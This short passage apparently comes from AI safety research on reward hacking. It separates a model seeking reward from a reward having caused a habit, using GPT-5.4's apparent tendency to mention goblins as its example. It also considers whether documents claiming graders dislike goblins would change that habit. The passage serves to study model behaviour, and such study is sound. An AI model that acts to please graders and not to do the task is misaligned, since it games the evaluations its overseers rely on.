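Whether a model seeks reward is also a separate question from whether a reward caused its behaviour. GPT-5.4 may have learned to mention goblins as a habit, without any belief about what a grader wants. Documents claiming that graders dislike goblins might then change that habit very little, even if the Nerdy reward had produced it.
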